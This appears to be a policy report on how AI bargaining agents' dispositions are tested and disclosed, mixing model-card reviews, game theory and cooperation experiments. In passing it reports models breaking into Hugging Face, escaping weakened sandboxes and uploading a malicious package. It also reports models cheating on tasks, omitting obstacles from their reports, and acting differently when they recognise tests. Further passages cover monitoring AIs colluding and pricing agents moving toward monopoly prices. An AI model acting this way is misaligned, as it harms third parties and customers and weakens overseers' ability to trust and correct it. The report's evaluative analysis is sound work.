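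One of the tests that Anthropic has used does include a threat. According to the online profile *Andon Labs*, the testing company of that name examined Claude Mythos Preview in a competitive version of Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run vending-machine businesses. The agents' instructions included a threat to shut down those that underperformed. However, the threat did not come from a rival that an agent could argue with or retaliate against. Measuring the threat's effect would also require running the same simulation without it.

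The word "cooperation" can be misleading in these documents. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described their level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. One of the behaviours it counted was "cooperation with misuse", which means going along with a user's harmful request. That has almost nothing to do with whether an agent shares a loading bay fairly with another firm's agent. The Opus 4.6 card does include tests with several agents at once on difficult web searches, but those agents work for the same user and have no conflicting interests.

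Google DeepMind spreads its reporting over several documents. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) offers "essential information" about the model, including its known limitations and safety performance. Model cards also summarise the results of frontier safety evaluations, which are published in full in separate reports. The policy behind those evaluations, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), begins by identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. Because it starts from what a model can do, a tendency to break promises would not by itself trigger an evaluation.

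### The statement about Opus 4.8

Claude Opus 4.8 did worse on Vending-Bench than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's card for the model attributes this partly to poor robustness against adversarial agents. This more unusual disclosure comes close to a public admission that others can exploit the model.

A manufacturer might reasonably expect an upgrade to make its agent harder to cheat, but here the newer model had a weakness that made it a worse shopkeeper. If the manufacturer had tested its buying agent on Opus 4.7 and then switched models, the old result could have given it false confidence.

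A Vending-Bench score measures exploitability only crudely, because a model can also lose money by ordering the wrong stock or setting bad prices. A more precise test would keep the business the same, replace honest counterparties with adversarial ones, and record how much the adversaries gained.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It proposes that an outside reader should be able to follow a developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the remedy and the remaining risk. If an agent is weak against adversarial agents, the manufacturer would want to know what the weakness cost, what the developer did about it, and which deals a person should still approve.

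Where such a finding appears may affect whether a buyer notices it. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lists Vending-Bench 2 among the capability tests and discusses Andon Labs' external testing in the chapter on alignment. Someone who reads only the safety chapters for signs that suppliers could exploit a model might miss a poor business result, or attribute it to a lack of skill. The result could reflect either exploitability or a lack of skill, just as the buying agent that overpays may be too trusting or may simply reason poorly.

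### Tests that follow incidents

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the company drew on the incident to build an evaluation of how its models treat outsiders. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0 percent.

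Anthropic's newest card has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries from which programmers download software. Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to one of these registries during a cybersecurity test, as Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

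These are measurements of agents' tendencies to harm third parties. They suggest that developers can test a disposition fairly quickly once they have a reason to. Developers may never have a reason to test how agents bargain, because small losses on many contracts attract less attention than a break-in.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This behaviour concerns candour towards the user, so it is not one of the four dispositions. But if a few added instructions can change it that much, a manufacturer that writes its own instructions should not assume that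 the Codex results apply to its buying agent.

### Why buyers cannot compare the cards

Suppose the manufacturer is choosing between an agent built on GPT and one built on Claude, and wants to know which is more likely to overstep its permissions. OpenAI reports a figure of 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Judged by these figures alone, the GPT agent appears safer.

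The two companies tested different things. OpenAI checked whether a model strayed from its target when the task was hard or impossible. Anthropic put its model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often it used files or credentials from outside it. Either model might have done worse on the other company's test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

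A model's settings can change its score on the same test. Claude Opus 4.6 has four "effort" levels, which affect how much it reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally stated that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at maximum effort. Two days later the company corrected this to "high effort". The extra reasoning at maximum effort had not improved the business results, so a customer that chose that setting would not have been using the configuration that scored best.

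The developers' figures also differ in how they are scored. OpenAI's overstepping figure is the share of cases in which the model did a particular thing. In part of its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 and reports the share that scores 6 or more. cheema (2026) explains this method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* while discussing one result, that the model's recognition of a test influenced a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts. A threshold of 5 or 7 could have produced a different percentage from the same transcripts.

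Comparing one developer's cards over time is easier, but the tests change and new models come out quickly. Anthropic introduced several new, harder safeguard tests for Opus 4.6 because models were scoring close to the maximum on the old ones. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, published its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 on 1 September, and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. A manufacturer that spent three months testing version 5.1 would have finished after version 5.2 came out.

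The Opus 4.6 card is a partial exception because it has a section that compares models from different developers using Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic has made available to others. Running one tool on every model removes some of the differences in tests and scoring. But Anthropic is still publishing a comparison that includes its own product, and it ran all the tests in the card except those attributed to a named outside tester.

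### Gray Swan's tracker

In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its own tests of several developers' models. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The rate was 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's two models differ so much that a buyer would learn little from the developer's name alone.

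UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has also measured how often models cheat, which it defines as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses an automated monitor to review the full record of the model's reasoning and actions. The institute checked the monitor against examples that people had identified, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

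Both projects make it plausible that an outside body could publish comparable scores for conduct towards counterparties. That body would need to give every model the same instructions, simulated suppliers and amount of money to lose. Existing cheating scores are no substitute, because an agent can follow every rule of its task and still bluff, bully or overpay.

Bargaining results would be harder to rank than cheating rates, where lower is nearly always better. Cooperation between competing sellers can amount to price-fixing, so a bargaining tracker would have to report results separately for different kinds of counterparty, and a model could rank first with one kind and last with another.

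## What theory predicts when an agent's dispositions become known

Publishing how a buying agent bargains may change what its owner pays, because suppliers who read the results can adjust their offers, whereas publishing how often a model cheats on its tasks does not change how often it cheats. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, predicts different adjustments for different dispositions. For example, publicity may spare an agent from threats if it doesn't give in to them, but it mostly helps suppliers if the agent is easy to exploit.

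### When a threat pays

Suppose a supplier's agent demands an extra 100 from a buying agent and threatens to stop deliveries if it refuses. Stopping deliveries would cost the supplier 25 in lost sales. If the buying agent concedes with probability p, the supplier's expected gain is 100p − 25(1 − p), so the threat is profitable on average when p is above 0.2.

Suppose half of all buying agents are yielding and concede with probability 0.9, while the other half are firm and concede with probability 0.1. A supplier that can't tell them apart expects a concession half the time. A threat then earns it 37.5 on average (50 minus 12.5), so it threatens everyone. If a regulator publishes each agent's concession rate, the supplier threatens only the yielding agents, because threatening a yielding agent earns 87.5 on average and threatening a firm one loses 12.5.

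The table adds the buyers' side, assuming that a stopped delivery costs the buyer 150.

| Buying agent | Chance of conceding | Supplier's expected gain from a threat | Buyer's expected loss, rates secret | Buyer's expected loss, rates public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.1 | −12.5 | 145 | 0 |
| Yielding | 0.9 | 87.5 | 105 | 105 |

While the rates are secret, a deployer is better off with a yielding agent because it attracts just as many threats as a firm one but has fewer stoppages. Once the rates are public, the firm agent costs its owner nothing, while the yielding agent still costs 105. Publication therefore gives developers a new reason to build firm agents.

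Yielding agents lose nothing from publication in this example, but only because suppliers already threaten them. If fewer than one agent in eight were yielding, the average chance of a concession would be below 0.2, and threatening agents at random would be unprofitable. The firm majority would then protect the yielding agents until publication identified them, which would raise a yielding agent's expected loss from 0 to 105. Publication would also expose yielding agents to new threats if each threat cost a supplier 40 to prepare. The supplier would not threaten an agent at random for an expected gain of 37.5 before that cost, but it would threaten a known yielder for 87.5.

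Publishing agents' dispositions can also make extortion more profitable, at least until developers respond. If half of 100 agents tend to give in to threats, suppliers earn 3,750 by threatening all 100 and 4,375 by threatening only that half.

How firm an agent must be to deter a threat depends on what the threat would cost the supplier to carry out. If that cost were 1 instead of 25, the supplier would gain on average by threatening any agent with p above about 0.01, which includes even the firm agents. Software can carry out some threats, such as flooding a company with complaints, at very little cost. The calculation also assumes that the supplier always carries out its threat after a refusal, and that it reads and believes the published rate. A supplier's agent that never checks the rate will threaten firm buyers anyway, and deliveries will stop when they refuse.

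The timing of disclosure also matters. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains that a target can discourage a threat by being visibly immune to it, but only before the other side has committed to it. Once the committed threat has arrived, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town". This favours disclosure before deployment over disclosure after the first incident.

One of Schelling's examples suggests a simpler kind of disclosure. Some trucks carried signs telling robbers that the driver could not control the alarm and lock. The food manufacturer could likewise give its buying agent no authority to raise a price after a threat, and tell suppliers so. A limit on what the agent is allowed to do is easier to check than a tendency.

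### Commitments that the other side can see

Schelling writes mainly about commitment, and his best-known argument is that binding oneself can strengthen one's position. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price paid is more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if it is "unambiguously visible to the seller", because a secret bet would restrict the buyer without influencing the seller.

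Schelling applies this to people who bargain for someone else. Their employer can give them instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see both the instructions and how fixed they are. An AI agent's written instructions would suit this purpose well if the manufacturer couldn't rewrite them in a minute. A supplier who sees a price cap of 50 cents a box may telephone the manufacturer and ask for a higher one. In the house example, the seller can similarly pay the third party a small sum to call off the bet.

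Visibility helps both sides when the commitment is a promise. Suppose the supplier needs a new machine to make the boxes that the buying agent has promised to buy. The supplier will invest in the machine only if it expects the agent to keep that promise. If the supplier knows only that agents often break their promises, it may turn down even the most reliable one.

Publicity works less well for agents that make threats. A buyer facing the threat above loses 100 by conceding and 150 if deliveries stop, so it should refuse unless the chance that the supplier's agent will follow through is more than two thirds. Suppose half of the suppliers' agents carry out 90 percent of their threats and the other half carry out 30 percent. A buyer that can't tell them apart expects a 60 percent chance of follow-through, so it refuses every time. Once the rates are public, the buyer gives in to the agents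 that usually follow through. Publishing the rates would therefore reward developers for building agents that carry out their threats.

When both sides can commit, they may also lose a deal that would have suited them both. If the buyer has irrevocably committed to paying at most $16,000 and the seller to accepting at least $19,000 before either hears from the other, they will not make a sale.

A test score is also a much weaker signal than an enforceable bet. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) concludes that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the advantage of committing first. A supplier who is certain of the buyer's commitment will attribute any contrary sign to error, so the buyer can drop the commitment without changing how the supplier responds. A supplier who foresees this will not rely on the commitment. The argument assumes that neither player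 randomises, so it is better read as a warning than a forecast. But a published promise-keeping rate is noisy, and it holds only for the tested configuration of model, instructions and tools.

### Agents that read each other's code

Software could in principle disclose its full decision rule, which is more informative than a score. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models games in which each player submits a computer program to act for them, and every program can read the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". If both players submit it, they cooperate and get 3 points each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Since neither player can gain by switching alone, the pair of programs is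 an equilibrium, and the players cooperate even though they play only once.

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure while the others tried to punish it. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, so full transparency makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee fair terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program could always cooperate while the other defected 60 percent of the time, for average scores of 1.2 and 4.2. This arrangement can last because the alternative is mutual defection, where the first program would score only 1.

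Requiring identical programs is also brittle, because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, two programs with the same intentions will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Later work looks at what the other program does instead of how it is written. One program defects unless it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic implies that two copies of this program will cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever, provided that each may search for long enough proofs.

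Another approach is a program that simulates its opponent. With a small probability it cooperates, and otherwise it does whatever the opponent would do against it. The chance of unconditional cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that these programs are easy to write and work even when the opponent's code is hard to interpret, but they can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

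Today's agents run on neural networks with a huge number of parameters, which other agents cannot usefully read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, avoid this problem by writing strategies as source code and having language models read them. The method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Players in these games mostly want the same thing, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work for a supplier and a buyer negotiating a price.

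Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study the more practical case, in which agents can see only part of each other. Their paper, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, gives each program a belief about its opponent, which may be exact, vague or empty. They prove that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes are the same as with no transparency, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

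Duclaux and colleagues apply this to tests that observe only an agent's behaviour. Such a test covers only the test situations, so the agent can do anything elsewhere without detection. Testing can deter opportunism only if the agent cannot tell tests from real situations. A published rate of kept promises is therefore of little use if the agent recognises the test.

Duclaux and colleagues found in prisoner's dilemma experiments that more transparency sustained more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in a simulation where successful programs became more common. They treat this as a danger because they are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other, and cooperation between those systems would be collusion. Cooperation between competing sellers' pricing agents would also be collusion.

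### Agents that simulate each other

A counterparty that can't inspect an agent may still be able to run a copy of it. If a disclosure names the exact model, instructions and tools that the developer tested, a supplier could rebuild the manufacturer's agent and rehearse the negotiation repeatedly. Regulators need those details to interpret a test result, but publishing them may reveal much more about the agent than the result does.

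Whether revealing an agent's dispositions is harmful depends on the situation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) begins with a case in which it helps. Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. An honest assistant would earn a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble would split equally, but a dishonest one would take the whole $150,000. Alice expects the assistant to be dishonest and doesn't use it, so neither she nor Bobble earns anything. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can now pay $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it will do.

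This creates an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats only 7 percent of the time. Alice pays for the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts the assistant without testing it. On average, she is $16,250 better off than without a deal, and Bobble is $25,000 better off. The simulation saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble was going to cheat, so a 7 percent chance of cheating makes it worth $7,000 to her, which is what it costs. If it cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1 percent of the time. In cases like this, a regulator that made testing cheaper would make agents more trustworthy. But there is another equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice leaves without running the simulation.

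When one side's gain is the other's loss, simulating the other side can benefit only the side that does it. Haggling over the last few cents is close to such a case once a buyer and a supplier are certain to make a deal. If the supplier can find out the most the buyer will pay, the buyer can't expect to benefit.

Simulation can even harm both sides. In another example, two partners could each earn 100 from a joint business, and one of them would then protect the money with a password. If the other partner could simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money. The partner who sets the password foresees this and refuses to start the business. The manufacturer may similarly refuse to use an agent if any supplier could extract the agent's highest acceptable price.

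Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation predicts the agent's exact action. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a simulation may reveal only how likely the agent is to cheat. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) shows that knowing this probability can still support trust, for instance when the other side can trust partially, as the manufacturer could by placing a small order before a large one. But this kind of simulation does not foster cooperation if the simulated agent sees the other side's move before making its own.

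Simulation can also support extortion. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), agents watch simulations of their own encounter, and the simulated agents may watch simulations too. No agent can be sure it is real, so defecting will probably only reveal its intention to defect, and the agents can sustain cooperation. However, one agent could use the same arrangement to make the other accept a bad deal in, for example, every tenth case.

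### Disclosing only to those who reciprocate

An agent may want to reveal one thing without revealing another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries about to go to war over territory. One has a strong army, and if it could prove this, the other would offer enough territory to avoid a war. But inspectors who measured the army's strength would also discover its weak point, which their country could then attack. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out and the two go to war, although both would have been better off dividing the territory peacefully.

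Transcripts of a buying agent's negotiations would have the same problem. They might prove to a supplier that the agent keeps its promises but also reveal that it usually raises its offer after the third refusal.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose agents that check each other's commitments before disclosing private information. Each agent shares its information and follows an agreed plan only if all the others are committed to doing the same. If one isn't, the rest withhold their information from it and punish it. In their model, such agents can reach any outcome in which no agent could do better without making another worse off, as long as each does at least as well as it would under punishment. For example, a strong country with a hidden weak point could admit inspectors whose government was bound not to attack that point.

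This needs much more transparency than now exists. An agent has to prove that the code it shares is the code that governs it, and that code may reveal the secret. One suggested remedy is a sealed digital box where copies of the agents inspect each other and report only what each has agreed to reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system or human institution has the necessary abilities. In the meantime, a regulator or an independent tester could do part of the job by confirming to suppliers that an agent keeps its promises, without sharing the transcripts.

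### Whether developers would disclose without a legal duty

If suppliers prefer agents that keep their promises, the developer of a reliable agent has a reason to publish its results even without a disclosure requirement. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how this incentive could lead almost everyone to disclose, an argument known as unravelling.

Suppose five agents keep 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of their promises. If no developer publishes its agent's rate, suppliers treat every agent as average, at 80 percent. The developers of the two best agents therefore publish. The average among the remaining agents falls to 70, so the developer of the 80 percent agent publishes too. The average then falls to 65, so the developer of the 70 percent agent also publishes. Only the worst agent's developer stays silent, and suppliers correctly infer from this that its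 agent is less reliable. On this argument, a law requiring disclosure would be unnecessary.

The argument holds only if every developer knows its own result and can prove it at no cost. Suppose that half of all developers have never tested for promise-keeping, that their agents also average 80 percent, and that suppliers can't tell who has run tests. The developers of the 60 and 70 percent agents can now stay silent and pass as untested. Suppliers would assume that a silent developer's agent keeps about 76 percent of its promises, which is more than either of these agents keeps. This is close to the actual situation, since the AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for most agents. If testing were mandatory, silent developers could no longer pass as untested, even if publication remained voluntary.

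Readers also have to agree on what a good result is. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, a firm may stay silent even if disclosure is free. That would apply especially to cooperativeness, since one manufacturer may want an agent that keeps a supplier loyal for ten years, while another may want one that gets the lowest price this quarter.

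Unravelling also requires readers to be suspicious enough of silence. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the people they were disclosing to weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A manufacturer that buys one agent every few years gets little feedback. Dranove and Jin (2010) review research on markets such as healthcare, education and finance in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. They report that unravelling often doesn't happen in practice, and see this as a reason for third parties to disclose quality instead.

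In cases such as car safety and hospital rankings, a better-informed buyer is rarely a threat to the seller, but bargaining is different. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where the party receiving the information would use it to take whatever the other side stood to gain from the deal. Full disclosure is then only one of many possible outcomes, and being able to disclose can leave a party worse off than if it had no proof to offer. For instance, if a manufacturer could prove the highest price it would pay, suppliers might treat a refusal to do so as a sign that the price was high.

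### Who should read what

For threat responsiveness, the theory favours giving test results to the deployer first. A manufacturer whose agent negotiates with suppliers can then act on a poor result before they learn of it, by changing the model or by removing the agent's authority to concede. The strongest objection is that secrecy removes the reward for building agents that stand firm against threats. Secrecy also may not last, because developers of firm agents will want to advertise them, and suppliers will then suspect that the remaining agents yield. A confidential filing protects a yielding agent only while there are other plausible reasons for its developer's silence.

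The case for restricting disclosure is stronger for exploitability, because a supplier who learns of an agent's weakness gains mainly at the buyer's expense. The deployer needs to know about the weakness to set spending limits, and a regulator needs to know about it to notice when thousands of agents share it. But suppliers negotiate every day and may discover the weakness themselves. If they do, secrecy would mostly keep customers from comparing agents, which would give developers less reason to fix the flaw.

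Whether to publish an agent's cooperativeness depends on how it cooperates. Publication can benefit both sides if the agent plays tit for tat, because a counterparty that knows this gains nothing by defecting before the last round. It would hurt an agent that always cooperates, because a counterparty that had been cooperating could start defecting without being punished. The theory therefore supports publishing how an agent responds to cooperation and defection, but not its cooperation rate alone. The most serious objection is that competing sellers could use the same information to find partners to collude with on high prices. When agents act for competitors, disclosure to a regulator is safer than publication.

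The case for publishing an agent's record to everyone, including counterparties, is clearest for promise-keeping, because a promise has no value to a supplier who doubts it. The main difficulty is that the published rate of kept promises may not match how the agent treats the supplier, either because the agent recognised the test or because its deployer changed its instructions afterwards. An agent's record of carrying out threats should go only to the regulator, because publishing it would make the threats more effective.

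## Experiments on cooperativeness and exploitability

Theory can predict how suppliers would use a published score, but producing the score requires measurement. Researchers have mostly tried to measure cooperativeness with games like the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are fixed and every choice counts as cooperation or defection. In these games, an older model cooperated far more than people do, while several newer ones hardly cooperated unless the rules made cooperation advantageous. Exploitability is harder to measure because the test needs an opponent that looks for weaknesses.

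### How a game becomes a measurement

A buying agent's single cooperative choice could reflect a preference for fair results, a prediction that the supplier will reciprocate, a misreading of the payoffs or chance. Experimenters tell these explanations apart by repeating the game and changing one feature at a time. Repetition shows how much of the behaviour is due to chance. Changing the payoffs shows whether the agent responds to incentives, changing the wording shows whether it responds to presentation, and changing the opponent shows whether its cooperation depends on how others treat it.

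*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model from 2024, in three games, each with six sets of payoffs. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player sees the other's move before moving. In a trust game, the first player can give up a safe payoff and rely on the second to share a larger one. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer.

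GPT-4o played all 18 versions 50 times. Each version ran as a separate conversation, so the model could not remember its earlier answers. It gave its choice in each role and its prediction of the other player's choice. The researchers discarded the 3.2 percent of answers that were not in the required format. To compare the model with human players, they adapted their instructions from an experiment that the economists Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger ran with 112 people.

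### What GPT-4o did differently from people

When GPT-4o moved first in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 97 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people. When it moved second, it cooperated 98 percent of the time if the other player had cooperated, compared with 31 percent for people, and almost never if the other player had defected.

People returned cooperation 15 to 50 percent of the time, and generally did so more often when cooperation paid more, while GPT-4o returned it 90 to 100 percent of the time. Raising the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 did not change the model's behaviour. The model also predicted that only about two thirds of other players would return cooperation, which was well below its own rate. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, call such assistants "nice but naïve".

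To put the model and people on one scale, Lu and colleagues fitted a formula to their choices. Leaving out a term for moral reasoning, it values an outcome as:

own payoff − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far the agent is ahead)

The number β measures aversion to being ahead. Lu and colleagues estimate it at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. In one version of the game, both players get 65 points if they cooperate, but the second mover can defect, taking 90 and leaving the first with 10. Subtracting β times this 80-point lead from the 90 points gives defection a value of 41.2 for GPT-4o, which is less than the 65 from cooperating, and 70.8 for people, which is more. In this version GPT-4o cooperated 98 percent of the time and people 31 percent.

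The estimates are less certain than they look. Chen and colleagues, who describe the same experiment, put β at 0.67. They also put GPT-4o's aversion to being behind (α) at 0.18, close to the human figure of 0.16, whereas the full study puts it at 0.04, which would mean that GPT-4o hardly minds being behind. Lu and colleagues caution that the estimates summarise the model's behaviour and do not measure its real preferences. A model that cooperated whenever possible would also appear to dislike being ahead.

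GPT-4o's response to defection depended on how its instructions were worded. When Lu and colleagues gave it the human participants' exact instructions, it kept cooperating even after the other player had defected, whereas under the other wording it retaliated. They consider the two sets of results similar overall, but the difference matters a lot for exploitability, because a supplier could cheat the agent without retaliation when it had the human participants' instructions.

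### Newer models and CoopEval

Chen and colleagues write that other frontier models show similar patterns to GPT-4o. But when Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's later reasoning models, cooperation fell to nearly zero, except that the models still accepted offers in the ultimatum game. The models also expected little cooperation from others.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found the same change in a broader set of models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, plus GPT-4o for comparison. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these.

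CoopEval uses the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the seller who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, and careful reasoning leads both to name $2, although both could have received $5. The trust game lets one player invest with another, who may share the proceeds or keep them. In the public goods game, three players can contribute points to a pot that grows by half and is then split equally, so a player gets back only half a point for each point they contribute.

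Tewolde and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with neutral labels to make models less likely to recognise a famous game. Every model played every other, and each combination ran three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. Three runs are too few to conclude much about one pairing, as the researchers acknowledge, so the averages across games are more reliable.

When the agents played each game once, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. That is much less than the 97 percent that Lu and colleagues recorded with a slightly later version of the same model. The games and instructions differed, and CoopEval told every agent to maximise its own points, so the newer models defected partly because they were following that instruction. But o3-mini and o4-mini defected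 under instructions adapted from those for human participants, so the instruction to maximise points is probably not the whole explanation.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that should, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. In the table, 0 percent is what the agents earn if all defect, and 100 percent is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

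| Rules of the game | Gain achieved by the original mix of models | Gain after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no extra rules | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partner each round, with that partner's record | 32% | Not calculated |
| The same, plus the records of the partner's past partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| A mediator to whom agents can delegate their move | 70% | 100% |
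| Contracts that attach payments to moves | 80% | 100% |

The same models thus look uncooperative or highly cooperative depending on the rules. If the packaging buyer will deal with one supplier for years, a one-round score would understate how cooperative it will be. If it will deal with a new supplier every week, a score from repeated play with one partner would overstate it. The models handled changing partners badly even when they could see each partner's history, cooperating less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

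According to an automated judge, self-interest was the most common justification in the models' reasoning under every set of rules. Cooperation based on self-interest should last only while it benefits the model. But the models did not always calculate well. With changing partners, they cooperated more when another round was less likely, the reverse of what theory predicts.

CoopEval also gives a rough idea of exploitability. On the scale used in the table, GPT-4o scored −13 percent in the one-round games, which is worse than if everyone had defected. Each of the others scored between 9 and 14 percent, largely because GPT-4o cooperated with them. As users switched to better-scoring models, GPT-4o's score fell to −34 percent. But these opponents defected against everyone, so the test doesn't measure how much GPT-4o would lose to an opponent that had studied it.

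### Retraining an agent's preferences

GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate in Lu and colleagues' games when it was told to be purely self-interested. They had more success with retraining. They trained two versions of the model, each on 400 worked examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma with new payoffs. One set of examples showed the choices of a purely self-interested player, and the other showed those of a "moral" player, who gives equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what it would earn if everyone acted as it does.

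After training, the self-interested version never returned cooperation in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, while the moral version did so 89 percent of the time. The estimated weight on moral reasoning in the moral version rose from 0.05 to 0.41, near the target of 0.5. However, the self-interested version still cooperated whenever it moved first, although defecting would often have earned it a higher payoff given what it expected others to do. Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of examples caused this.

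A deployer could make a similar change. If the food manufacturer trained its buying agent on a few hundred examples of past negotiations, the developer's published results might no longer apply to it.

Lu and colleagues next tested whether the new preferences carried over to a task absent from the training examples. Two agents sold competing products and set prices for 300 rounds, with three runs for each combination. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. One set of instructions stressed long-run profit, while the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales.

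| Both sellers use | Average final price, profit instructions | Average final price, undercutting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Some of the training did carry over. Under the profit instructions, the original GPT-4o set prices 81 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, while the moral version went only 37 percent of the way. The original model, which had been generous in the prisoner's dilemma, was the worst for customers because it was cooperating with a rival seller.

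However, the evidence is thin because the experiment covered one simple market with three runs per pairing, and the two accounts of it disagree. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes charged more than a monopolist would and that the self-interested version settled at the monopoly price. Lu and colleagues report no prices above the monopoly level and an average of 1.73 for the self-interested version. The instructions also affected prices more than the training did. Changing the instructions moved GPT-4o's average price by 0.31, while the moral training lowered it by 0.20 under the profit instructions.

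A moral agent competing with a self-interested one tended to pick a price and keep it. The self-interested agent could rely on this and earned more. Predictability can make an agent easier to exploit even when its behaviour is otherwise admirable.

Training can also have unintended effects on behaviour. Chen and colleagues report that the moral version scored 0.84 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), up from 0.22 for the original. This side effect was welcome, but a deployer who trains an agent to bargain harder can't assume that any side effects will be beneficial.

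### One greedy agent in a group

The games described so far mostly involve two players, but an agent may also share a resource with several others. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which four agents share a resource, such as a fishery. They discuss how much to take and then take it. A run lasts at most 12 rounds, and the resource collapses if the agents take too much.

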